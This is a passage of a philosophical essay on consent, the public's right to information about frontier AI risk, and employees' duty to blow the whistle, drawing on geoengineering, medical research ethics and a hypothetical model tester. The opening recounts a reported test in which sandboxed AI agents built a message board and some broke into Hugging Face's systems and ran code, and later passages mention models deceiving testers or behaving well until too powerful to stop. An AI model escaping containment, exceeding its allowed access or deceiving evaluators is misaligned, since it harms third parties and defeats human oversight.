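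People also have no way to opt out of a risk imposed on everyone. Wong asks how consent to geoengineering could be voluntary if it affects people who refuse just as it affects everyone else. People can decline to use a chatbot, but that does not remove them from the danger. The campaign website *Do not accept* recounts a Reuters report of August 2026 about a test at OpenAI. The company had meant to seal about 1,200 AI agents off from one another and from the internet. The agents built a message board, and some 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that stores other people's AI models, and ran code there. Hugging Face did not have to buy or install anything to be attacked.

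Nobody can tell the public the true probability of an AI catastrophe, but this does not by itself rule out consent. A volunteer in the first trial of a drug can give valid consent if the researchers are honest about how little they know. Explicit consent to an AI model would need the same honesty, including an admission that there may be dangers nobody has thought of. It is unclear whether most people could weigh such a vague warning.

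### Implied consent and the use of AI products

Implied consent is permission inferred from conduct. In the version Wong describes, people who have accepted a technology with a certain level of risk have indirectly accepted any similar technology that is no riskier. The engineer Chauncey Starr compared technologies in this way in 1969. Other writers infer people's acceptance of risk from what they buy. If people understood the old technology, they do not need to know anything about the new one, but the experts comparing the two need a reliable measure of both risks.

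For AI there is no such measure and no good comparison. Wong objects that the method works only for risks whose probabilities someone can estimate, which excludes the very improbable events with enormous effects that Nassim Taleb calls black swans. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across different parts of life, though someone who takes chances on the road may be very cautious about medicine. Wong worries most that if experts can infer consent from a formula, they can decide for everyone else without asking. For AI, the people with the best data for the formula work for the companies that want the permission.

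A simpler version of the argument, with more popular appeal, is that people may have consented to AI development by using its products. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to use it.

The argument that people consented to the risk by using AI tools has three faults. First, most users did not know what the companies' staff believed about the danger. Second, many felt they had little choice because their colleagues or competitors were using the tools. Some people who say they wish social media had never existed stay on it for the same reason. These two faults could shrink as people learn more and employers press them less. Third, consent covers only what a person agreed to, so the argument would fail even if every user were well informed and completely free. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list has not consented to an attempt to build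 superintelligence, just as a patient who gives a blood sample has not consented to surgery.

Users also have no authority to accept a risk for anyone else. If half the world used AI and knowingly accepted the danger, the other half would still not have accepted it. Hansson allows that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with particular people, such as its customers and employees. A developer might therefore get valid consent from customers to risks that fall only on them, such as bad advice. Wide use of a product is also evidence that it benefits its customers, and a consequentialist should count those benefits, but they don't entitle customers to consent for people who don't use it.

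*Do not accept* makes fun of the idea that people have agreed to the risks of AI. It is written as a user agreement whose clauses begin "You accept that", including one about AI companies already losing control of their systems. After each clause, readers learn that they do not have to accept it. In an important sense they do, because rejecting every clause leaves them exactly as exposed as before.

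### Hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under certain conditions. In its ideal form, which Wong traces to the philosopher John Rawls, perfectly rational people choose principles under fair conditions, and the rest of us are bound by what they would choose. In less idealised forms, the imagined people live in roughly our own circumstances, including shortages and inequalities of power.

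This model would be the easiest for a developer to satisfy, and so the easiest to abuse, because nobody has to be asked. Only the person working out what people would say needs any information. A company could keep its test results secret, conclude that any reasonable person would accept the risk, and announce that it had the public's hypothetical consent. Nobody outside the company could check that conclusion without seeing the results.

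The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the standard objection to hypothetical consent in 1975. People who would have agreed have not agreed, so it is unclear why their imaginary agreement should bind them. If the justification lies in the values behind the imagined choice, such as fairness, then, as Wong says, we could appeal to those values directly and leave consent out. Wong also doubts that everyone would make the same choice, because people with different religions and ideas of a good life disagree reasonably about where humanity should be heading. People also disagree about acceptable risk. Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of catastrophe for answers to the greatest questions, and many people would not accept 0.02%.

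In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch argues that the objections do not always succeed. He distinguishes two things we might care about in autonomy. Sovereignty is, roughly, having the final say over one's own life. Nonalienation is living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. Doctors cannot respect the sovereignty of a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious, but they can still ask what she would have wanted and avoid treating her in a way she would find abhorrent.

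Hypothetical consent is defensible when the people at risk can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient. But the public can be asked, and guessing people's answers denies them the final say even if the guess is right. Future generations are more like the unconscious patient, so hypothetical consent may be the best we can do for them. Even then, it is biased towards taking the risk. If the gamble on AI goes well, our descendants will probably be glad that someone took it, and if it ends in extinction, there will be no descendants to regret it.

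A government could also replace some of the guessing with evidence by bringing together a random sample of citizens, giving them balanced briefings and several days to discuss them, and then asking what they thought. Their answers would be a better guide to what an informed public would say than the rational agents that philosophers imagine. But the briefings would be limited by the information that the developers and their staff were willing to supply.

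### When a group says no

Some groups are small and organised enough to refuse as groups. In its *HOME manifesto* (2025), the campaign Hands Off Mother Earth calls for an end to outdoor geoengineering experiments and insists on the right of Indigenous Peoples to "Free, Prior, and Informed Consent". A people holds this right collectively and exercises it through its own laws and ways of making decisions, so no single member has a veto. In 2021, a post from the University of Eastern Finland discussed the Sámi Council's resistance to an outdoor geoengineering experiment. Such cases show that a group can meaningfully refuse consent if it has institutions that can speak for its members, which humanity as a whole does not have.

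A refusal may not always be decisive. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) respond to the common view that nobody should attempt solar geoengineering without the consent of states and their citizens. They argue that consent "is not absolute" and that others may override a refusal when it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. This is an intuitive idea, since a man who sets fire to his neighbour's house has no right to stop firefighters from crossing his lawn to put it out.

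The argument is stronger against governments than against citizens. A child in a country with high emissions has done very little to cause climate change, and it's hard to see why she should lose her say because of where she was born. The argument also depends on the remedy working. The neighbour would have a better case for keeping the firemen out if they might make the fire worse.

Pacaol and Tumulak's principle does not help AI developers. They cannot say that the people who object to the risk caused it, because the developers are creating it themselves. The potential benefits of AI do not change this, because the objectors did not cause the diseases it could cure, and most of them have caused little of the climate change it could slow. The principle is more useful to the developers' opponents. If most of the world's governments wanted to halt the most dangerous kinds of AI development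 and a country that was home to the leading companies refused, that country would be a main contributor to the danger, and the principle might allow the others to override its refusal.

### Collective authorization

In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer wanted informed consent to be one of the rules for geoengineering research. By 2013, Wong reports, they had given up the medical model and argued that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Van de Poel similarly replaces individual consent with four of his sixteen conditions for responsible experiments with technology. The subjects must be informed, a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and the subjects must be able to influence it and to withdraw from it.

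This is collective authorization, and it handles Hansson's objections better than consent does. No individual has a veto, and a legislature can amend a proposal or order a different one, so people do not have to take or leave whatever a company offers. It also doesn't assume that the losing side agreed. Van de Poel worries that a majority might sacrifice a minority to the common good, so some of his other conditions require a fair distribution of risks and benefits, extra protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm. Extinction would affect everyone, which gives some protection against a selfish majority, but nobody could withdraw from the risk.

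A vote of representatives will not satisfy everyone. Wong argues that the model of consent people prefer depends on the political order they believe in, and that believers in direct participation will want explicit consent. Also, no existing parliament represents everyone a frontier developer puts at risk. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". That is a demand for collective authorization, but the phrase doesn't specify which public has to agree or by how large a majority.

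The quality of any such body's decision depends heavily on what its members know. The Stanford Encyclopedia names the Condorcet jury theorem as a famous argument for democracy. The theorem shows that when people vote independently, a large majority vote magnifies their individual tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose that 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and that each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance, perhaps because someone has misled them all slightly, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time.

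How much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer is partly a question of values and may have no right answer, so the theorem may not settle it. But voters also need to judge facts, such as whether the latest models deceive their testers or whether a company can shut them down. On those questions, the theorem's assumption that voters judge independently is a weak point. If nearly everybody relies on the same few companies for information, voters' mistakes will not cancel out, and adding voters will not help much.

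The public also needs to keep receiving information. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the consent of the governed includes the power to revoke it, so members of the public need ways to raise problems with AI systems after their release. It proposes collecting reports from many individual users, because the people who run a system cannot fully understand how it behaves in the world without hearing from those who have dealt with it. Such reports could reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but they would work less well for a system that behaved perfectly until it was too powerful to stop, because users would have nothing to report. The earliest signs of that danger would probably appear in the developer's own tests, and a legislature could withdraw its approval in time only if someone at the developer told it the results.

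## Why information might be owed where consent was never sought

The second idea in premise 3 is that people exposed to a danger have a claim to information even if nobody asks them to decide anything. The obvious objection is that disclosure matters only because it makes permission valid. A surgeon explains the risks of an operation because she wants the patient's permission, so a company that never asks for permission seems to have nothing to explain. On this view, people could complain that they weren't asked, but they would have no further complaint about not being told.

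Medical researchers sometimes inform patients without first seeking their consent. As O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues explain in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (2025), American ethics boards may waive consent for a trial that poses no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. Such a trial might compare two treatments that doctors already use every day. They think researchers should still tell patients about the trial by default, and should have to justify saying nothing. They point out that patients want to know, may have concerns that the board missed, and may suspect something sinister if they find out later. In one trial, staff gave every eligible dialysis patient a written explanation and a number to call to opt out.

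Researchers can sometimes tell people about a trial but cannot sensibly ask each of them for consent. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, describe a trial that compared staffing an intensive care unit at night with and without a senior doctor in the hospital. The researchers randomly assigned a staffing method to each block of seven nights. Every patient had the same staffing on a given night, so none could choose their own. Frontier AI is similar in that its risks are shared, so people cannot choose them individually.

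These trials are nearly harmless, but an American rule covers far more dangerous ones. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out when researchers may test treatments on people in life-threatening situations who cannot consent. Researchers must tell the affected communities about their plans, the risks and the expected benefits beforehand, and must tell the subjects afterwards. If a subject dies before anyone can reach the family, the researchers must still inform the family if they can, even though there is no longer any treatment to accept or refuse.

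An objector could say that all these rules belong to a practice that starts from a duty to seek consent, and that companies outside medicine never had that duty. So the claim to information needs reasons that also apply outside medicine. There are four main candidates. Information may let people protect themselves. It may let them object, vote, sue or bargain. Withholding it may deceive or manipulate them. Finally, a company that fails to meet a stronger claim may still owe people information, as it would owe them compensation.

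Suppose a company keeps a tank of poisonous gas above a town, and its engineers have found a crack. In one version, the tank will burst within minutes and nobody can escape. In a second, residents have a week to leave. In a third, one resident has asked the company never to tell him about such dangers. In a fourth, two companies have cracked tanks, and one says nothing while the other announces that its tank is sound.

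### Protecting oneself

If the residents have a week to leave, the case for telling them is very strong. They need to know when the tank might burst, how far away to go, and how sure the engineers are, since a family with a newborn might leave over a risk that others would ignore. They don't need the metallurgist's report or the board's minutes.

If people have only minutes' warning, this argument gives them almost no claim to information. Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took the same view of a giant asteroid that nobody could stop. He said that if people can do nothing about a warning, there is "no point in issuing a warning at all" (*Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, The Independent). This goes a little too far, because people who are about to die may want to ring their children or pray. Sommer also saw an "opportunity to spin the problem"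 when uncertainty is high, which is much harder to defend because people may still be able to do something.

A person may choose not to learn about a risk to himself, but he may not make that choice for his children. Suppose two companies each have a cracked gas tank, and one says nothing while the other tells residents they are safe. Both leave people in danger, but the second does more harm because it also persuades residents who had smelled gas to stay.

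Self-protection is the most natural reason for warning people about AI dangers, but it supports a claim to some warnings and not others. A hospital that hears that a new model is good at finding software flaws can repair its systems. The reason is weakest for the worst danger, human extinction, because nobody can move out of its range.

### Objecting, voting, suing and bargaining

People who cannot escape a danger on their own may still be able to stop it by acting together. The residents could sue, ask the council to have the tank drained, or demand that the company pay for a new one.

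Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Ethical risk for AI*. People who cannot make decisions about a risk depend on those who can, and may be dominated by them, meaning subject to their power without having a say. Douglas and colleagues think decision-makers therefore have responsibilities to the people exposed, which may include telling them about the risk. Applying this to extinction goes further than they do, but people's dependence would also be greater.

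This argument has a gap, because a company might reply that its neighbours have no right to interfere in its business, and so no right to information that would help them interfere. Premise 2 helps fill the gap. If imposing a serious risk requires consent or a justification in its place, the company owes that justification to the people at risk, who cannot judge it without the facts. This seems to be the most direct route from imposed risk to a claim on information. It is a reconstruction, but Largent and colleagues come close to it when they say that researchers who skip consent should give the community a public justification for the study. They add that researchers who expect to explain themselves may be less likely to design studies they could not defend publicly.

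This reply supports the fullest claim of the four. A council deciding whether to drain the tank needs to know the odds, what the town gains from the plant, what a safer tank would cost, and whether the company has ignored earlier warnings. A legislature deciding about AI would need test results, an honest account of their limits, and the developers' plans for later models. It would also need to know whether the developers keep to what it approved. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill similarly suggests that the public might approve a genetic database as a whole and individuals might consent to particular uses of their data, but only if people can easily check that what happens is what they agreed to. Individuals can't consent separately to extinction risk, so protection would depend entirely on the public checks.

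The main weakness of this reply is that it gives people a weaker claim to information the less power they have. Residents with only minutes to live cannot hold a vote. Citizens of a country whose government has no influence over the leading AI companies would have a weaker claim than Americans, though they have less protection from those companies. They can still protest, or press their government to negotiate, and they may not discover what power they have until they know there is something to oppose. But someone who could do nothing would need a different argument.

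A resident who would rather not know about the risk from a company's tank can stay away from the council meeting, but he cannot ask the company to keep the facts from everyone else. If one company says nothing about its tank and another says its tank is sound, the second does more to prevent opposition, because residents who have heard nothing may still become suspicious and ask.

### Silence and deception

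The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that consent procedures are valuable because they provide reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. She rejects the usual view that consent matters because it respects autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as bold and independent ones. She also thinks informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because a town cannot adjust the purity of its water to suit each resident.

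Together, these two claims answer part of the opening objection. If doctors ask for consent to guard against deception and coercion, then deception and coercion must be wrong even where no one asks for consent. A water company does not need each customer's approval for its purity standard, but it may not lie about what is in the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that doctors may sometimes keep information from patients, but that outright lies surely remain forbidden. O'Neill is writing about patients, research subjects and tissue donors, so applying her view to an AI developer and the public extends it.

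A rule against deception gives people only a limited claim to information. A company that calls its cracked tank sound has deceived the town, but a company that says nothing may not have. A doctor who conceals a fatal prognosis deceives the patient because the patient expects to be told bad news and takes silence as a good sign. Residents who have never heard from the company cannot infer anything from its silence. So if they have a week to leave and the company says nothing, a rule against deception gives them no complaint, even though information would help them most in this case. The Encyclopedia describes a similar gap in medicine. If a patient misunderstands a crucial risk after an excellent explanation, the doctor should try again, even though the doctor has not committed fraud.

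The claim to information grows stronger once a company starts reporting on safety. If it publishes a safety notice every year and leaves the crack out of the latest one, residents will think there is nothing to report. Frontier developers publish test results and safety policies, so a developer that omits a worrying result is more like that company than one that publishes nothing. Even a report that leaves nothing out can mislead. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who puts the hopeful news at the beginning and end of a prognosis, and says it is an open question how far such mild manipulation undermines consent.

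A company's motive for keeping quiet also matters. According to the Encyclopedia, it is usually wrong to intentionally exploit a patient's ignorance, even for something as minor as a blood draw. A company that hides the crack because the residents would otherwise make it drain the tank is exploiting their ignorance in much the same way. This is worse than never having thought to tell them, and it can make keeping quiet almost as bad as lying.

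On this reply, the company may stay silent if nobody can escape, but it may not use Sommer's "spin". It may also leave alone the man who does not want to know, as long as it tells him the truth if he later asks.

### What a company still owes

In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, Hansson and Peterson (2001) try to reconcile people's right not to face involuntary risks with the right of industries to carry on risky work. They argue that a company that overrides people's right takes on "residual obligations" to compensate them, communicate with them, improve its safety, search for knowledge, and have an appropriate attitude. They therefore count communication as an obligation, alongside the compensation that McCarthy thinks people may owe.

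One reason to include communication on the list is that people have an interest in knowing what others have done to them and their property, even if they can do nothing with the knowledge. Suppose a man breaks his neighbour's window to rescue a child while the neighbour is on holiday, and has the glass replaced before she comes home. He has paid for the damage in full, but most people would think he should still tell her. O'Rourke and colleagues appeal to a similar interest when they discuss the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people the illusion of a wonderful life while they floated in a laboratory tank. They take one lesson to be that people have an interest in understanding the activities and relationships they are really part of.

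On this view, residents with only minutes to live have a claim to know about the tank, even if the knowledge is useless. They would have no such claim about an asteroid, because nobody imposed it on them. Sommer's reasoning does not distinguish between the two cases, but most people probably would. An extinction caused by AI would be more like the tank. Developers could not compensate anyone afterwards, so telling people in advance is one of the few duties they could still perform.

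The emergency research rule is some evidence that people are owed information about a risk for reasons other than claiming compensation, so the duty to inform them may remain even when compensation is impossible. The rule requires researchers to inform a dead subject's family and does not mention payment, though the family might use the information to sue.

Everyday risks raise a more awkward problem. If McCarthy is right that people have a right against every risk, however small, a woman who makes toast might have to warn her neighbours about the fire risk every morning. The duty to communicate must therefore apply only above some level of seriousness, which brings back the disputes over thresholds and normality. That duty would cover AI on any plausible account if the estimates of its danger are even roughly right.

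This reply supports giving people a fairly full account of the danger and the reasons for imposing it, but not the detail a legislature would need. A company that stays silent withholds information it owes, and one that reassures people also deceives them. Because the information is owed to them, people can decline it.

### People who would rather not know

O'Neill thinks patients should control how much they hear. Doctors should give them a limited amount of accurate information and easy ways to get more, such as leaflets and conversations. A patient who does not seek more has judged that he has heard enough, so nobody has deceived him. The Encyclopedia adds that a patient's request to be spared the details is easy to accept if he can cancel it at any time.

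This works because a doctor can tell one patient and not another, but a siren wakes the whole town. O'Neill's genetic cases are closer to the problem of public warnings. A young person who tests positive for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, may reveal that a parent with no symptoms will develop it too. The parent may have chosen not to find out. O'Neill points out that requiring relatives' consent would obstruct people who want to know about themselves. The same reasoning applies to the resident who does not want to hear about the tank. He can ask the company not to knock on his door, but he cannot require it to cancel the public meeting. If the siren is the only way to save his neighbours, he will have to accept hearing it.

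Some people would understandably rather not know the odds of human extinction, since the knowledge may be frightening and they may be able to do little with it. O'Neill's layers suit them well, because a developer could publish the facts where anyone can find them without pressing them on people who would rather not look.

But the layers fail if the first one gives people no reason to look at the second. A sign reading "chemicals stored here" would not prompt anyone to ask about cracks. Posting a thousand pages of engineering data would not help either, because, as O'Neill observes, too much complex information can keep people from understanding what is at stake. The first layer should therefore be short and include the worst of what the company believes. A frontier developer, for example, might state plainly how likely its staff think a catastrophe is and how much they disagree.

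### Why disclosure is no substitute for permission

People who want AI development stopped may be suspicious of any argument that the public is owed "at least" information, because a developer could publish its estimate of the odds of extinction, carry on as before and consider the matter settled. Hansson and Peterson call conscientious compliance with the residual obligations an essential component of what makes it acceptable to expose others to risk, but that does not make it sufficient. Researchers who met only the public disclosure condition of the emergency research rule would be breaking the rule. It also requires, among other things, that the subjects' lives already be in danger, that the available treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, that the study offer the subjects a prospect of direct benefit, and that an independent committee monitor the data. A frontier developer could not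 meet the requirement that lives already be in danger, because most of the people it puts at risk are not in mortal danger.

Public inaction after a warning is not permission. O'Neill cautions against treating a failure to protest as consent, since people may not have noticed or understood the danger, or may be cynical or afraid of the consequences of objecting. Residents who stay in town after a warning may have nowhere else to go. People who do accept a danger may have agreed to it only as vaguely described. O'Neill cites the parents at Alder Hey, a British hospital, who had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs, though organs are made of tissue. Similarly, someone who is unconcerned to hear that AI "carries risks" has not accepted a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

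O'Neill thinks patients can check that nobody is coercing them because they can change their minds and withdraw. Nobody can withdraw from a risk of extinction, so a completely candid developer would remove the worry about deception but not the worry about coercion.

Legislators may require companies to publish reports because that is easier than restricting what the companies do, and the reports may then make restrictions seem unnecessary. But the reports may also lead to restrictions, because residents who learn about the crack are more likely to demand that the company drain the tank. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the town, and a philosophical argument cannot settle it.

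The taxi driver could also tell his passengers about the engine and jump the bridge anyway, but telling them would give him no more right to jump.

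## Who must disclose, and to whom

According to premise 4, only insiders have some of the information that people are owed. This is clearest before a model's release, or if the company only ever uses the model in-house, because outsiders can't test it. Once customers can use a model, skilled outsiders can test it and find much of what the developer found.

Most insiders, however, know only part of what is happening. A researcher may know that one test went badly but not that another team has since fixed the fault. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years at OpenAI, on teams preparing for AI smarter than most humans, and lists having information withheld from them among the warning signs for employees. So the premise holds in a modest form, which is that for some dangers, at least one insider knows something true and important that no outsider could discover in time.

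The public's right to know about AI dangers doesn't establish that a particular insider must disclose them, just as a child's right to schooling doesn't establish whether parents, a church or the government must build the school.

### The company and the state

The company has the first duty to disclose because it creates the risk. It also knows the most about the risk, and it can disclose it without any employee having to defy an employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes a long dispute about corporate social responsibility, meaning things companies do for others that the law doesn't require. Its famous example is Merck, which developed a drug for river blindness although the patients were too poor to pay, and was still giving it away in 2021. People can reasonably disagree about whether Merck was obliged to do that, since it did not cause river blindness.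 A frontier developer does create the risk it would warn people about, so its warning is not a favour of this kind. Milton Friedman's objection, that managers should make money for shareholders and leave social problems to others, therefore has much less force here.

John Ruggie, in work for the United Nations, gave states the primary duty to protect human rights and companies the duty to respect them. If respecting people's rights includes telling them about a danger you create, protecting those rights includes making companies tell them. Companies have obvious reasons to withhold the worst information. Citizens also hand over part of public life to companies if each developer decides how much they should hear about its models, as the philosopher George Brenkert complains they do when companies choose which social ills to treat. A legislature can put the same questions to every company and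 punish false answers.

States can fail at this too. Officials may never ask about the danger, or they may accept a misleading answer. An employee can fix either problem by telling them the truth. But officials may also know the truth and withhold it, perhaps because they want their country's companies to stay ahead. In that case, only telling the public will help.

### What could oblige an employee to speak

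Suppose Marta tests models at a frontier developer. Three weeks before a release, she finds that the new model can guide someone with no biology training through making a dangerous virus. No earlier model could do this, and the company has publicly promised to report such results. Her manager says the test was flawed, refuses to rerun it and leaves it out of the safety report. Two colleagues who ran the test with her say nothing.

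If Marta takes the result outside, she will be a whistleblower by the usual definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She is an insider going around the normal chain of command to solve a problem, and she is disclosing nonpublic information about illegal or immoral activity. She doesn't need to show that anyone broke a law. An engineer who repeats odds of extinction that the chief executive has already given in an interview is not a whistleblower, because that information is public.

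Many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firms loyalty. Ronald Duska disagrees because he sees a job as an exchange of money for labour. Marta does not need to settle this dispute, because even those who believe in a duty of loyalty think a more important duty can override it.

Richard De George's conditions, quoted in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, are the usual starting point. Employees may go public about a product if it will do serious and considerable harm, and if they have told their superiors and, getting no satisfaction, exhausted the company's internal channels, up to the board of directors. They must go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and "strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent" the harm.

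Once Marta has been to the board, she probably meets all five conditions. She has the test logs, and publicity could well prevent the release. The one difficulty is that De George writes of harm the product *will* do, while Marta knows only that the model could help someone commit murder. But the condition is better read as covering serious chances of harm, since otherwise it would excuse almost every engineer with a safety worry.

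The conditions fit a general fear of extinction much less well. An engineer who puts the odds of extinction at 10% cannot document that figure well enough to convince an impartial observer, because informed observers disagree widely. Going public might also stop one company while its rivals continue. De George would therefore permit this engineer to go public after trying internal channels, but would not require it.

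This result depends heavily on the last condition, which is too strict for a right to know. Under it, publicity is valuable only as a way of preventing harm, but people may have a claim to hear about an imposed risk even if they can't stop it. Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, distinguishes reporting to the authorities, which fails if they do nothing, from informing the public about government wrongdoing, which is worthwhile even if the wrong is likely to continue. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* also includes a justification based on increasing people's autonomy, which is closer to the claim of the people exposed than De George's is.

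Michael Davis objects to the focus on harm for a different reason. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer whose testimony to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster came too late to save the space shuttle's crew. Davis holds that a whistleblower's duty should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In his view, an employee must publicly reveal what she knows if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she does.

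Davis would say that Marta has to speak, since her testing lends credibility to a report that leaves out her worst result, but that the company's cook has no such duty. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, makes the related point that officeholders in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract unjust practices, and so in their responsibility for them.

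If the wrong is hiding the result, Marta ends her part in it by revealing the result. If the wrong is exposing people to the danger without justification, she could reveal the result and still contribute to the wrong by working on the model. She would then have as much reason to stop that work as to speak.

Davis's account is weakest on resignation. Because the duty depends on an employee's continuing contribution, it covers only current insiders. Many find this odd, since it implies that Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed a tobacco company's manipulation of nicotine, was not a whistleblower. The account would also let Marta meet her duty by resigning and saying nothing. Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default for people who can no longer uphold their principles. That may be good for Marta's conscience, but the people at risk would learn nothing, and the company would lose someone likely to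 object next time. Complicity helps explain why Marta's duty is stronger than the cook's, but not why strangers have a claim on what she knows.

Ceva and Bocchiola's *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organization's practices of public accountability, but that as an individual act of dissent it can be praiseworthy without being a duty. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* explains the reasoning behind the duty. The roles in an organization depend on one another, so one person's misconduct threatens the whole, and a colleague who reports it helps the organization correct itself. This describes Marta's job rather well. The company hired her to find dangerous capabilities, and failing to act on what she finds defeats the purpose of hiring her.

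Jing objects that this picture assumes a transparent organization that already works well, and Marta's managers have shown that theirs doesn't. Santoro objects that such disclosures should remain a last resort and not become common practice. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, suggest using the duty view and the last-resort view together, which seems right for Marta. Reporting inside the company is an ordinary part of her job that she shouldn't skip, but going outside is an extraordinary step that must be justified by the public's claim as well as her job description.

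### Promises of secrecy

Marta signed a confidentiality agreement when she was hired. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* treats breaking such an agreement as breaking a promise, which can be justified and still leave "moral residue", such as an obligation to apologise or make amends.

Whatever Marta owes the company, the people at risk were not parties to the agreement. A promise gives its recipient a claim on the person who made it, but it cannot cancel a claim that somebody else already has. If the mechanic in the taxi had promised the driver never to discuss the engine, the passengers' claim to hear about it would be just as strong.

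The company could better reply that Marta knows about the result only because she promised to keep secrets. If companies could not trust their staff, they would tell them less, write less down and perhaps test less, and everyone would be less safe. Lawyers defend professional secrecy in a similar way, since clients would not otherwise confide in them. This is a good argument for protecting code, product plans and customers' data, but a poor one for hiding serious dangers to strangers. A company that stopped testing for fear of leaks would fail in another duty, and it can't use the threat of that failure to demand silence.

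The promise still affects what Marta may reveal. She can say what the model can do and that the company left it out of the report, without revealing how engineers built the model. Delmas (2015) argues similarly in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that unauthorized disclosure of classified information can be justified if it is suitably constrained and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. An employment contract should give way more easily than a state secret, because it has only the employer's authority behind it, whereas a state secret may have an elected government's.

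Saunders recalls that OpenAI threatened to take equity worth millions of dollars from departing employees if they criticised the company, and kept these terms secret from current staff until outside pressure helped end the practice. A promise made under that kind of threat has little moral force, although fear of losing the money may still keep people quiet.

### How much an employee must give up

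Tyler Shultz told a regulator that Theranos, a company selling blood tests, was deceiving people about its products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the company's lawyers then cost Shultz's family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Delmas cites a survey in which more than 60% of the whistleblowers who responded had lost their jobs in reprisal. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) asks whether whistleblowing goes beyond duty, given such risks.

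De George's conditions reflect a familiar rule that nobody has to make huge sacrifices for other people's interests. Delmas agrees that costs can override the duty to disclose, and that ordinary citizens need not risk their lives to report crimes. But she points out that civic duties such as military service can demand a great deal.

The rule about sacrifice concerns helping others, and it is a much weaker excuse for harming or deceiving them. If Marta's manager asks her to sign the incomplete safety report, she should refuse even if she loses her job for it. Going to the press would be helping others, so whether she must do that too depends on how much she would sacrifice and how large the danger is. Suppose this is the release described earlier, with 80 expected deaths, and speaking has a one in ten chance of preventing it. Speaking would then save eight lives on average. That seems enough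 to ask someone to risk a job, but not many years in prison.

It also seems fairer to measure a sacrifice by what a person has left than by what she loses. By that measure, a senior researcher who forfeits millions in shares but has another offer within a week sacrifices less than a technician whose visa depends on the job. Anonymity can reduce the sacrifice, but it would not protect Marta much, because only three people ran the test.

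Her two colleagues could have reported it too. When several people know, each may expect someone else to act, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each person would lose a tenth as much by speaking as they would gain from the truth coming out. If everyone acts on that calculation alone, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.1^(n/(n−1)), where *n* is the number who know. That chance is 1% with two people and almost 9% with twenty, because each person in the larger group is so much less likely to speak.

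That prediction about motives doesn't reduce anyone's duty. The people at risk need one true report, and until someone makes it, everyone who could make it owes it to them. Marta and her two colleagues each have the full duty, because a third of a warning would be no use to anyone. Once she reports, her colleagues no longer have to, but they should confirm what she says if anyone asks. The option of acting together also makes the duty harder to escape, since three signatures are more convincing than one and a whole team is more awkward to dismiss. Before acting on this, Marta should ask her colleagues why they have said nothing, since they may be afraid or may know of a fault in the test.

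### Choosing a recipient

Delmas requires that whoever receives a report show the will and the power to hold wrongdoers to account. Under racial segregation in the American South, officials had the power to prosecute white people who attacked Black people, but not the will. In Mafia-ruled southern Italy, the authorities arguably lacked even the power until the 1990s. The same test works for dangers from AI, but the recipient must also understand the finding. Marta should start with the recipient who can act with the least harm to legitimate secrets, and to innocent people if she is wrong.

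Disclosure normally goes to the company's own safety body. This is enough if the body's members can delay the release or fix the model, and do so before anyone is exposed, because then no imposed risk remains to disclose. But many such bodies can only advise. Saunders objected that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. If that happens at Marta's company, telling the safety body is not enough, even if its members agree with her.

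De George would then send her to the board. But if the board next meets in two months and the release is in three weeks, the meeting would come too late. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a more sensible version of the condition: she must use as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. An email to the directors with a short deadline would meet that condition.

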